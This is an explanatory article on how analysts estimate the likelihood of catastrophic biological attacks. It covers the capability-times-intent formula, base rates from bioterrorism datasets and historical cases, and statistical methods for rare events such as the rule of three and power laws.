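# Capability, intent and base rates in estimating catastrophic biological and technological risk

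## What is being estimated

A human-made catastrophe, such as an epidemic from a laboratory-made virus, requires someone who is able to cause it and who either wants to or is careless enough to do so by mistake. People who study these catastrophes try to estimate how likely it is that both conditions will be met in a given year. Most of the published work on this question concerns biology, though analysts of nuclear terrorism and cyberattacks face it too.

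The estimated probabilities are small, often well under 1% a year, and there is little direct evidence for them because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Definitions therefore matter more than usual. Two analysts with the same view of the risks can publish estimates that differ tenfold if one counts only lone attackers or uses a higher threshold for a catastrophe.

### Capability times intent

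The usual starting point is a formula that the American political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* identifies this line as the source of the defence analysts' adage that threat equals capability times intent. If either factor falls to zero, the perceived threat disappears, so a government can try to reduce either weapons or hostility. Singer, who was writing about disarmament, proposed handing weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough notes that when the Soviet Union fell, the intent disappeared but the capability remained.

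Singer's equation was new in multiplying capability by intent, but the pairing is older. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, found both terms in a 1936 American book on combat intelligence and in CIA assessments of the Soviet Union from 1948 onwards.

The adage drops two of Singer's qualifications. His formula is about perception, and both of its terms are estimates, so it describes how one government assesses another, not how likely an attack is. It also has no units, so analysts who want a probability have to supply them. In work on biological risk, capability usually means the chance that a person or group would succeed at the technical and practical steps if they tried, and intent means the rate at which people set out to cause mass harm by a given route, per million people per year. If, to use invented numbers, 100,000 people could carry out a certain attack and such people attempt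 it at a rate of 0.1 per million per year, multiplying the two gives 0.01 attacks a year, or roughly a 1% annual chance.

Even with units, multiplying capability by intent leaves out several factors. Later writers added opportunity, meaning access to materials and a suitable moment to act, and vulnerability, meaning how exposed the target is. Vandepeer cites a 2005 study from RAND, an American research organisation, that treats terrorism risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Without consequence, a plot that could kill ten people scores the same as one that could kill ten million. The multiplication also ignores chance, since a capable and determined attacker may release a virus that dies out. Finally, it assumes that the people able to attack are the same people who are willing to, a link that some analysts expect AI to change.

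The formula's most awkward omission is accidents. It gives zero when intent is zero, yet a laboratory can leak a pathogen without anyone intending harm. Vandepeer reports a related criticism from the decision researchers Cynthia Kurtz and David Snowden, who object to the assumption that states always act deliberately.

Vandepeer objects that intelligence agencies developed the approach for states, whose armies can be counted and leaders watched, and then applied it to terrorists, for whom neither is possible. One result is circular reasoning. Australia's security service cited the attacks of 2002 to 2004 as proof that al-Qaeda and allied groups still had both intent and capability. An attack shows that a group had both at the time, but the group may have lost its best people and put its targets on guard, which would leave it less capable afterwards.

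### The working vocabulary

A threat model specifies who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what would have to go right for them. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) examines "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one to five people, taking no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic with it. His model excludes anthrax attacks and state weapons programmes, which need separate estimates.

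A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure. For rare human behaviour the unit is normally the person-year, one person observed for one year, so a town of 50,000 people contributes half a million person-years in a decade. Righetti cites a US homicide rate of 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year, which is 50 to 80 per million person-years. His central guess is that people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would set out to start an epidemic at a rate of 0.03 per million person-years, more than a thousand times lower than the homicide rate.

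Nobody can measure that second rate directly, so it has to be estimated from a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to stand in for the one in question. Past attempts at biological terrorism are one candidate. Righetti also looks at mass shootings and at pilots who deliberately crashed their aircraft. Each class gives a different rate, and choosing between them requires judgement.

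A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has already happened. Righetti estimates a chance of about 20% that a virus, once somebody has made and released it, will kill more than 10,000 people. The condition can change the probability a great deal. People who have managed difficult laboratory work are probably more skilled and persistent than average, so they are more likely than a randomly chosen person to cope with the practical obstacles. Righetti points out that if they succeeded mainly through luck, the condition makes little or no difference.

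Righetti's central estimate for his threat model is 0.15% a year before any further help from AI. His 90% credible interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, meaning he thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range. The top of the range is seventy times the bottom, so quoting the 0.15% alone leaves out how uncertain he is.

### From one year to many

An annual chance of 1% comes to about 10% over ten years. The exact method is to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from one. With an annual probability p, the chance of at least one event in n years is

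1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A constant 1% annual probability gives a 9.6% probability over ten years. Multiplying the annual probability by the number of years is close enough while the total stays small, but over a century it would give 100% instead of the correct 63%. Righetti's 0.15% a year becomes 1.5% over a decade and about 14% over a century.

The same formula also converts a probability over several years into an annual one. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That corresponds to about 13% a year, rather than the 10% obtained by dividing 50% by five.

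The calculation assumes that the annual risk stays constant and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Terrorism fits these assumptions poorly. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. When the risk changes, the analyst multiplies together each year's chance of no event and subtracts the result from one. Five years at 0.15% followed by five at 1% give a 5.6% risk over the decade.

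Uncertainty about the rate also matters over long periods. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. The chance of an event over ten years is then 9.2%, close to the figure for a known annual risk of 1%. Over a hundred years it is 47%, compared with 63% for the known risk, because an event is already very likely at the higher rate and the extra annual risk adds little.

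### Probability and expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. An accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year. A pandemic that has a 0.01% chance of happening each year and would kill ten million people is a hundred times less likely, but its expected toll is a hundred times higher, at 1,000 deaths a year.

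*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts forecasts about genetically engineered pandemics into expected deaths during a hypothetical future period of heightened danger. In the version based on specialists' views, each year of that period has a 0.49% chance of a pandemic that kills between 1% and 10% of humanity, and a 0.0228% chance of one that kills everybody. The paper assumes that the milder pandemic kills 2% of humanity on average, so extinction accounts for more than twice as many expected deaths even though it is about twenty times less likely. In the version based on superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of accuracy, the annual chance of extinction is only 0.0002%, and total expected mortality is about eleven times lower than in the specialists' version.

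Epidemic death tolls are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large epidemics account for much of the total harm. Righetti compared several ways of estimating the average death toll of an epidemic, and most gave between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of any expected toll therefore depends on events for which there is little data.

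Righetti estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year for his own threat model. His central estimate of the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year, so more than 99 years in every hundred would pass without one, and the 2,000 is not a forecast for any particular year. It is the median of a simulated range from 146 to 35,000, which is so skewed that the mean is well above the median. Multiplying the 0.15% by his central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year.

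### Whose act, and how many deaths

States, organised groups and lone individuals differ so much in resources that one estimate can hardly cover them all. According to figures that Righetti collects, the Soviet Union spent around $35 billion on biological weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. For lone attackers, he assumes a budget of between $10,000 and $1 million. These actors also differ in number. An analyst can study hostile governments one at a time, but has to use rates for potential lone attackers because there are millions of them.

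Harm in any of these categories can be deliberate or accidental. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a Soviet state weapons programme, but its release was a mistake. Laboratory accidents also require a different unit of exposure, such as a year of work in one laboratory, because they do not depend on how many people want others dead.

Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if a transmissible pathogen causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. This definition includes the 2009 swine flu but excludes the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Excess deaths are those above the normal number, not just those that doctors attributed to the disease. For COVID-19, he contrasts 2.5 million recorded deaths in the first 72 weeks with about 20 million excess deaths over three years.

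Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, use a death threshold ten times higher. Their Forecasting Research Institute survey asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a "human-caused epidemic" with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist answered 0.3%. *The Returns to Science* uses much higher thresholds still, defined as shares of the world's population.

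| Source | Act covered | Deaths needed to count | Central annual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Deliberate attack by one to five people | More than 10,000 | 0.15% |
| Williams and colleagues | "Human-caused epidemic" | More than 100,000 | 0.3% (specialists) |
| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | Genetically engineered pandemic | More than 1% of humanity, roughly 80 million | 0.18% (specialists) |
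| Same | Same | More than 10% of humanity | 0.0216% (specialists) |

The table's estimate for 100,000 deaths is twice its estimate for 10,000. For the same kind of act, the higher threshold can't be more probable, because every epidemic that kills 100,000 people also kills 10,000. Part of the reason for the mismatch must be that "human-caused" includes groups and states and, in its ordinary sense, accidents, while Righetti counts only lone wolves. It may also be partly that different people gave the answers. Some other questions are broader still, such as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, which covers epidemics in people, animals or plants before 2030, whether they follow a leak or a deliberate release.

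Converting an estimate from one death threshold to another requires an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A common choice is the Pareto distribution, under which every tenfold rise in the death toll divides the probability by the same factor. In the last two rows of the table, that factor is about eight. Using it to extrapolate from 80 million deaths down to 100,000 turns the specialists' 0.18% into an annual chance of more than 80%, which is absurd. Either the curve is much flatter at smaller death tolls, which is plausible if an engineered virus tends to spread widely or hardly at all, or the two sets of specialists disagree about the danger. The published figures are not enough to determine which.

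## The record of biological attacks and why it is thin

Any base rate for biological attacks starts with a list of past attacks. Researchers have compiled several lists, with totals ranging from fewer than ten events to hundreds. Most of the difference comes from what each compiler chose to count.

### What the datasets count

The main dataset belongs to START, the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, at the University of Maryland. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and "violent non-state actors", including terrorists, insurgents and cults. Using a 2024 version, Righetti reports 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, 263 of them successful. Biological agents account for 130 of the attempts and 26 of the successes. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a slightly later version with 593 events between 1990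 and 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. About 132 of the events and 28 of the attacks involved a biological agent.

Righetti's totals nearly match START's, but he appears to count as success in obtaining a weapon what START calls an attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. One of START's own tables gives the share of events that were attacks under the heading "success", which may explain the difference. A plotter arrested with a finished toxin has obtained a weapon without attacking anyone, yet Righetti's count treats that plotter as having failed. His 20% success rate for biological agents may therefore be too low as a measure of how often plotters obtain a weapon, although unrecorded attempts would bias it upward.

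War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, published older START figures covering 1990 to 2013. Of 88 CBRN events in the United States, 35 were plots or failed attempts to acquire an agent, six involved possessing an agent without using it, and 47 were attacks. The American success rate is therefore 53% if success means attacking and 60% if it means acquiring an agent. By 2024 START had recorded 125 American events but only 49 attacks, so nearly all the growth came from plots and possession. Some of the added events are older cases, because START's staff searched as far back as 2000 for events they had missed.

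START built the forerunner of this database, POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors), because it judged that earlier datasets were either very narrow or recorded too little about each event, and that most gave a rumour the same weight as a court record. Only START's own Global Terrorism Database was still being updated. That database is far larger, with some 21,500 attacks in Europe alone by Righetti's figures, but it is a poor guide to rare weapons because it focuses on attacks and, Righetti warns, may leave out plots that police foiled or the plotters abandoned.

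The case histories of W. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, reach back further. For his working paper *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, revised until 2001), he investigated 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century. He included criminals and covert state operators because he expected to find few terrorists. Excluding the state cases, he confirmed 180, of which 137 were threats or hoaxes, mostly about anthrax. In ten of the other 43 cases the perpetrators had only shown an interest, in 12 they had acquired an agent, and in 21 they had used one or tried to. Sixteen of those 21 cases were criminal, with motives such as murder or revenge, and five were terrorist.

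| What counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alleged case, hoaxes and covert state activity included | 1900–2000 | 269 | Carus |
| Confirmed non-state cases, hoaxes included | 1900–2000 | 180 | Carus |
| The same without threats and hoaxes | 1900–2000 | 43 | Carus |
| Confirmed use or attempted use | 1900–2000 | 21 | Carus |
| The same, terrorists only | 1900–2000 | 5 | Carus |
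| Terrorist use that verifiably made people ill | 1900–2000 | 1 | Carus |
| Ideological events with a biological agent, plots included | 1990–2024 | About 132 | Binder |
| Ideological attacks and attempted attacks with a biological agent | 1990–2024 | 28 | Binder |
| The same, toxins excluded | 2012–2024 | 0 | Binder |

Toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, account for much of the biological total. A toxin can kill the person who receives it but cannot multiply or spread to anyone else, so it cannot start an epidemic. Binder finds that 51% of the biological events involved a toxin, and since 2011 nobody in the database has attacked or tried to attack with any other kind of biological agent. Of the 48 events Righetti examined in which individuals acting alone pursued a biological agent, 13 involved something other than a toxin.

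Even those 13 mostly concern agents that do not spread well between people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher whose work Righetti draws on, therefore reviewed the organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons between 1970 and 2024 and asked which would have sought a pandemic agent if biology had allowed it. She found one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. These are judgements about what people would have done, and another reader of the same histories could easily count three or fifteen.

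The record also leaves out some attacks because of their motive. START keeps purely criminal events out of its main database, which therefore omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012. Binder's team has begun a separate collection for such cases, which so far holds 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Twenty-nine of them involve biological agents, all of them toxins.

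Totals also depend on whether the compiler counts acts or perpetrators. Carus counts Aum Shinrikyo as a single user of biological agents, while START lists each event separately, so one group can account for most of a year's total. In 1998 the Chinese government attributed 22 events to one group, which make up almost all the Chinese events in the database. The 593 events average about 17 a year over 35 years, but no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

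### The cases that carry most of the evidence

In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. The cult wanted to keep residents of the nearby town of The Dalles from voting in an upcoming election. Carus reports an estimated 751 illnesses, about 45 hospitalizations and no deaths. Among the cases he collected, which span a century, this is the only terrorist attack that verifiably made anyone ill.

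The Rajneeshees did not want anyone to know there had been an attack. Carus found that nearly all the bioterrorists he studied also wanted to keep their attacks secret, since their plans often depended on an outbreak looking natural. The first official account of the salad bar attack came out in 1997, thirteen years after it happened. A researcher compiling a list of attacks from official publications in 1990 would have missed the most harmful case of the century.

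Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of a rich and determined group that failed to build biological weapons. Its members included skilled scientists, some trained in microbiology, and they tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Carus found no evidence that they had produced either. They reportedly also took an interest in Ebola, which, unlike the other two, spreads from person to person. The cult eventually killed people with a chemical weapon instead. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the toll of its sarin attack at 14 dead and 50 severely injured.

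Sceptics about bioterrorism cite Aum because so much money and training produced no biological casualties, while people who worry more cite it because the cult plainly wanted mass death, which few groups ever have. Both readings are fair, but they rest on one organisation, which may have failed for reasons of its own. Carus adds that American intelligence had ignored Aum's rise altogether, although the cult was openly hostile to the United States, which bears on the quality of the record.

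The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and, according to Transformer, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The chief suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. If he was responsible, his job had already given him the skill and the material. Righetti writes that Ivins's suspected motive was to win political support for his vaccine research. That aim is partly political and partly about his career, so whether the letters belong in a database of ideological attacks depends on how the compiler interprets his motive. Binder concludes that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and confined to criminals with inside access.

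None of these attackers used an agent that spreads readily from person to person. The other three terrorist users on Carus's list offer no better precedent. Polish resistance groups reportedly used biological agents against German forces early in the Second World War, but a claim that they killed 200 Germans is unconfirmed. In 1952 people associated with the Mau Mau, the Kenyan independence movement, apparently poisoned cattle with a plant toxin. A group called Dark Harvest protested by dumping anthrax-contaminated soil outside a British weapons laboratory, in a form very unlikely to hurt anyone. The list therefore includes no successful terrorist attack with a contagious agent, though what an analyst can infer from that is a separate statistical question.

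Older histories include more cases, but a careful compiler could use few of them. *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), a summary of a later review by Carus, concludes that many events in the literature never happened and that few details survive about some that certainly did. The review also found that illicit use had been more frequent than many people realise but had limited effects.

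### Cases from 2026

Recent arrests fit the older pattern of toxins and hoaxes. India's National Investigation Agency has charged a Hyderabad doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to use ricin, a plant toxin, on behalf of Islamic State (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning*). In Ohio, a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He has a conviction for a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*).

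Both cases are still allegations. If they are proven, a compiler would probably record the Indian case as an ideological plot. The Ohio case is harder to classify because a possession charge doesn't establish a motive. It could go into START's main database, the criminal collection, or neither until more comes out at trial.

Hoaxes also make the record hard to interpret, because the total depends on how they are counted. In November 2026 federal authorities charged an Oklahoma man with mailing hundreds of letters containing white powder to public officials before the midterm elections. The FBI found yeast or flour in the letters it had fully tested, according to MPR News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). This is one hoax if counted by sender, but if counted by letter it exceeds the 137 threats and hoaxes that Carus confirmed for the whole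 twentieth century. Counting by letter would therefore hide any trend in the data without adding evidence about who can make a weapon.

Illegal laboratories are even harder to count. In 2023 the authorities shut one in Reedley, California, that held HIV, the COVID-19 virus and other agents. Righetti notes that officials found it through a breach of building rules, without knowing beforehand that it was a biological laboratory. The attack datasets exclude such a laboratory unless investigators can show that its operators planned to hurt someone. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as 31 December 2024, so it does not include the 2026 cases either.

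### Attempts that nobody records

The record is thin partly because attacks are rare. Twenty-eight biological attacks and attempts in 35 years is fewer than one a year worldwide. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet no one has surpassed the anthrax letters. An attack that killed thousands would also be hard to miss, even if its cause stayed hidden for a while. The list of deadly attacks, unlike the list of attempts, is therefore probably close to complete, at least in countries with a free press.

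Plotters often give up early and leave little trace. START has identified 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple who had considered ricin in 2016 turned to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plan, tried to bomb an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before the police stepped in. Binder thinks many people who carried out conventional attacks may have looked into CBRN weapons first, though this is unproven. If they dropped the idea before telling anyone, only the conventional attack would be recorded.

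Counts of foiled plots are also biased. Binder observes that the number of plots known to have stopped short of an attack rises and falls with enforcement, and that it lagged behind Islamic State's attacks by one to two years. A high count in a given year may mean that more people plotted or that the police looked harder.

American police have no general duty to pass such cases on. Righetti quotes a 2022 FBI assessment that there is "no mandatory incident reporting requirement" for ideologically motivated crimes that state, local, tribal or territorial authorities handle themselves. Police may also prefer not to publicise a case. Even a public trial can leave gaps in the record. A criminal group released an irritant gas in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017, and Binder notes that the long trial never established how many people the attacks had injured.

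Information also arrives late. In an early version of his study, Carus counted 12 confirmed terrorist cases, only three of them from the 1990s. After more research he had 27, including 19 from that decade, and he reversed his view of the trend. In START's figures, which also cover chemical and radiological weapons, events rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally fallen since about 2000. A drop in the latest few years of any such series is suspect because some cases have not yet come to light.

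### The ricin example

Righetti uses ricin to show how many incidents public records might miss. He counts about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century on a public list, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true rate was above ten a year. Over 25 years that would mean at least 250 cases, and the public list would include about 3% of them.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The list contains incidents that reached the public, while the specialists meant an "intention rate", which could include people who made a crude start and stopped. The specialists may also be wrong, since Righetti gives no count to support their belief.

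START's criminal collection allows a rough check. Ricin features in 20 of its 29 biological events worldwide (69%). Across the whole collection, 62% of events took place in the United States. If that share holds for ricin, there were about 12 American cases, nearly all within a decade, or a little over one a year. The collection uses only open sources and excludes anyone with an ideological motive. So the figure of 0.3 a year is too low by a factor of three or four, even before counting any secret cases, but the open record doesn't support ten a year.

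A thirtyfold undercount of ricin cases, if it exists, is little evidence of how many attempts to make contagious viruses go uncounted. Ricin attracts people with a grudge against a particular person, and local police can close such a case without telling anyone outside the county. Making a contagious virus takes longer and needs more equipment, and police might notice it more often or fail to recognise it at all.

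Undetected failures also make the record understate the number of attempts and overstate the success rate. Suppose that for each of the 130 recorded biological attempts, nine more failed unseen. There would then have been 1,300 attempts, and the same 26 attacks would imply a success rate of 2% rather than 20%. Multiplying attempts by the success rate gives 26 either way. An analyst who raised the estimate of intent to allow for the hidden attempts but kept the 20% success rate would overstate the risk tenfold. Hidden cases change the total only if some were successful attacks mistaken for natural outbreaks or accidents.

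The number of failed attempts matters for forecasting what a new tool would do. If 1,300 people try and nearly all fail, technology that makes the difficult steps easier could help many more people than if only 130 try.

### Secrecy and information hazards

START works entirely from public material. Binder states that the team used no restricted government records, unpublished reports or interviews with investigators. Some of the most useful documents are official ones that outsiders seldom see, such as the background reports American courts receive before sentencing. Intelligence services presumably know of plots that never came to court, and Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information can narrow down the rate of intent in more ways than outside researchers can.

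AI companies, which are also outsiders, test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. To interpret the results, they need to know who might try and what is stopping them. In the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic admitted that "we have a limited understanding of the threat actors", of the capabilities that matter, and of how those capabilities translate into real risk. According to Transformer, which quotes the passage, the company attributed this partly to restrictions on access to information. Although developers can test how well a model answers virology questions, they cannot measure how many people would use the answers to do harm, and the agencies best placed to estimate this do not publish what they know.

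Governments withhold evidence, and so do researchers, who keep back findings they regard as information hazards (true information whose spread could help someone do harm). Righetti does not discuss which viruses might start an epidemic or report his interviewees' views on how an attacker might release one. These omissions are sensible, but they mean readers cannot check the parts of the estimate where the specialists disagree most.

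Specialists can also disagree because some have seen unpublished evidence. On one of the practical obstacles in Righetti's model, a large cluster of survey respondents gave far higher chances of success than the median, and some of them cited unpublished tests. The gap may therefore reflect what they have read rather than how they judge it. Taking the median, as most surveys do, gives no extra weight to people who have seen more evidence. But unpublished tests also don't receive the outside criticism that might expose their mistakes.

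### Missing denominators and shifting definitions

A base rate also needs a denominator, which here is the number of people who could have carried out an attack. START's database of individual perpetrators shows how little is known about that group. It lists 541 people, and the education level of 393 of them is unknown. Without that information, nobody can say whether science graduates are more or less likely than others to attempt an attack, or how much training the successful attackers had.

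Geography also distorts the division. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and 62% of the events in START's criminal collection. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Americans commit such crimes at nearly forty times the rate of everyone else. Binder thinks it more likely that American court records are easy to obtain. If so, dividing the worldwide count by the world's population gives a rate that is much too low, and an analyst would do better to use only American events and the American population. That leaves fewer events, and it assumes that the rest of the world resembles the United States.

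The word "bioterrorism" has no fixed meaning. The FBI and the US Department of Defense define terrorism as violence meant to intimidate or coerce. Carus rejected that test because it would exclude a cult that wants everyone dead and groups like the Rajneeshees, who were secretly trying to win an election. He counts any use or threat of a biological agent for an ideological cause. The choice of definition affects the counts specialists give in public. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" bioattacks in all of history, and contrasted this with cyberattacks, where both successes and failures are plentiful. START lists 28 biological attacks and attempts since 1990 alone.

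Technology changes faster than cases accumulate. At the rate in START's data, it would take more than 12 years to collect ten new biological attacks or attempts, and most of those would involve toxins. The most recent case that involved anything other than a toxin was in 2011, long before chatbots could answer laboratory questions. Transformer reports that by the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Righetti describes a similar dispute in which people who think making viruses is very hard rely heavily on case studies from the 1980s and 1990s, while their critics answer that the methods have since become simpler. The historical record can't settle that dispute because hardly anyone in it has tried the newer methods.

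### What governments could publish

A government could publish much of the missing information without helping an attacker. It could report how many biological cases its police and intelligence services investigated each year, divided into toxins, other agents that do not spread between people, and contagious agents. It could also report how far each case got, from interest through possession to use, and whether it ended in an arrest, a failure, a change of mind or the discovery of a hoax. Reporting suspects' education in broad bands would fill the largest gap in START's data. START already publishes the same categories for the cases it can find.

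The specific agents, suppliers and methods used in an attempt, why it failed and how police noticed it should all stay secret, because those details could help the next person do better. If a country had one case involving a contagious agent in a given year, publishing that fact might identify the suspect or expose an investigation, so the figures would have to come out after a delay and in blocks of several years. Even a bare total carries some risk, because a very low one might lead a plotter to think that nobody is watching.

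In the United States, the first step would be to require local police to report such cases to the FBI, which could then release national totals. An annual count of ricin investigations would be enough to test the specialists' belief that there are ten or more cases a year, and it would give a poisoner no practical help.

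## What few events, or none, can show

If we count from the 1970s, when genetic engineering began, about 50 years have passed without a terrorist starting an epidemic. An annual risk of 10% would produce such a run only about one time in 200, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. But it does little to separate lower risks, because a 1% annual risk would produce the same run 61% of the time and a 0.15% risk would do so 93% of the time.

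### The rule of three

Suppose epidemics of this kind happen at a constant rate of λ a year, independently of one another. The chance of none in n years is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, statisticians usually set that chance at 5% and solve for λ:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n years, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its annual probability at about 3/n. After 50 years without an event, the limit is 3/50, or 6% a year. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have performed an operation more than 30 times without a disastrous complication.

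The 6% is an upper limit on the risk and a poor estimate of it. At that rate, a record this long with no events would still occur one time in twenty. To say how probable the different rates are, an analyst also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates before looking at the record. Multiplying the prior by e^(−λn) and rescaling gives the updated distribution.

A uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. After n years without an event, the updated distribution has a mean of 1/n, or 2% a year when n is 50. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the annual rate, and so gives more weight to low rates. With the same data, it halves the mean to 1% and lowers the 95% upper limit from 6% to 3.8%.

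Statisticians have not agreed on which prior to use when no events have been observed. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable way of handling a count of zero without a prior, and compared several. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior among those meant to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for using what the analyst already knows instead. Suppose an analyst who has studied how hard these attacks are starts from an exponential prior with a mean of 0.15% a year. Fifty years without an attack lower that mean only to 0.14%, because the prior already carries as much weight as 667 such years.

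The same paper warns that choosing a high number to be on the safe side can backfire in later calculations. Multiplying Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic by the 6% limit gives 150,000 expected deaths a year, forty times the figure for a risk of 0.15%. A government that budgeted on that basis could take money from more pressing dangers. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits.

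### How long one would have to watch

Righetti thinks his 0.15% a year would rise to about 1% if future AI systems gave attackers substantial help. Observation alone would take centuries to tell those two rates apart. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is under one rate than under the other. After n quiet years, the ratio in favour of the lower rate is

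(0.9985 / 0.99)ⁿ

Each year without an event raises the likelihood ratio favoring an annual rate of 0.15% over one of 1% by less than 1%. After 50 such years the ratio is about 1.5, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a 60% chance. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 350 event-free years (ln 20 / ln(0.9985/0.99)).

An epidemic is nearly seven times as probable in any given year under the higher rate, so a single one would offset the evidence from about 220 quiet years. One might well occur during the wait even if the lower rate were correct, since a 0.15% annual risk gives a 41% chance of at least one epidemic in 350 years.

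### From small attacks to large ones

Even with few large earthquakes on record, seismologists can estimate their frequency from the many small ones, because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the Richter scale. This pattern is a power law, the same curve as the Pareto distribution.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied the idea to 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. They asked how likely at least one was to kill as many people as died in New York on 11 September 2001, which their database puts at 2,749. They first removed that attack from the data, which left a truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people as the largest.

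In a simplified version of their calculation, the chance that an attack killing at least ten people kills at least x is roughly (x/10)^(−1.4), so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. For 2,749 deaths, this gives 0.000385 per attack. Their data include 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, so the expected number killing at least 2,749 is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

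The full method resampled the data 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time, to allow for the small number of large attacks. Clauset and Woodard also tried two other heavy-tailed curves, because the data could not show which of the three was right. The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, with 90% intervals spanning 6% to 67%. Data from START's Global Terrorism Database gave 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%. An attack on that scale was therefore not extremely unlikely, but its probability remains uncertain by a factor of several, even with thousands of events in the data.

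Forecasts are also uncertain because the number of future attacks is unknown. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a report by a group of scientists who advise the US government, assumed about 240 deadly attacks a year and estimated a 7% chance of another one this large within a decade. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19% to 46% chance if attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and a 4% to 12% chance if they fell to 400.

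### Extrapolating to extinction

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) extends a power law much further, to estimate the chance that biological weapons would wipe out humanity. It compares the result with estimates from two other methods, and the answers differ enormously.

| Method | Judgement it depends on | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|---|
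| Survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford | Participants' own views of engineered pandemics before 2100 | 2% |
| Risk from research on dangerous pathogens | One resulting pandemic in 10,000 ends in extinction | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | One in ten biological catastrophes that kill over 5 billion people ends in extinction | 0.005% to 0.014% |

The highest figure is more than 12,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present all the figures as rough first guesses and call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". The survey participants estimated the risk of extinction directly, but they had no record of accuracy on such questions. The other two methods start from data, then rely on a guess about how likely a terrible pandemic is to cause human extinction.

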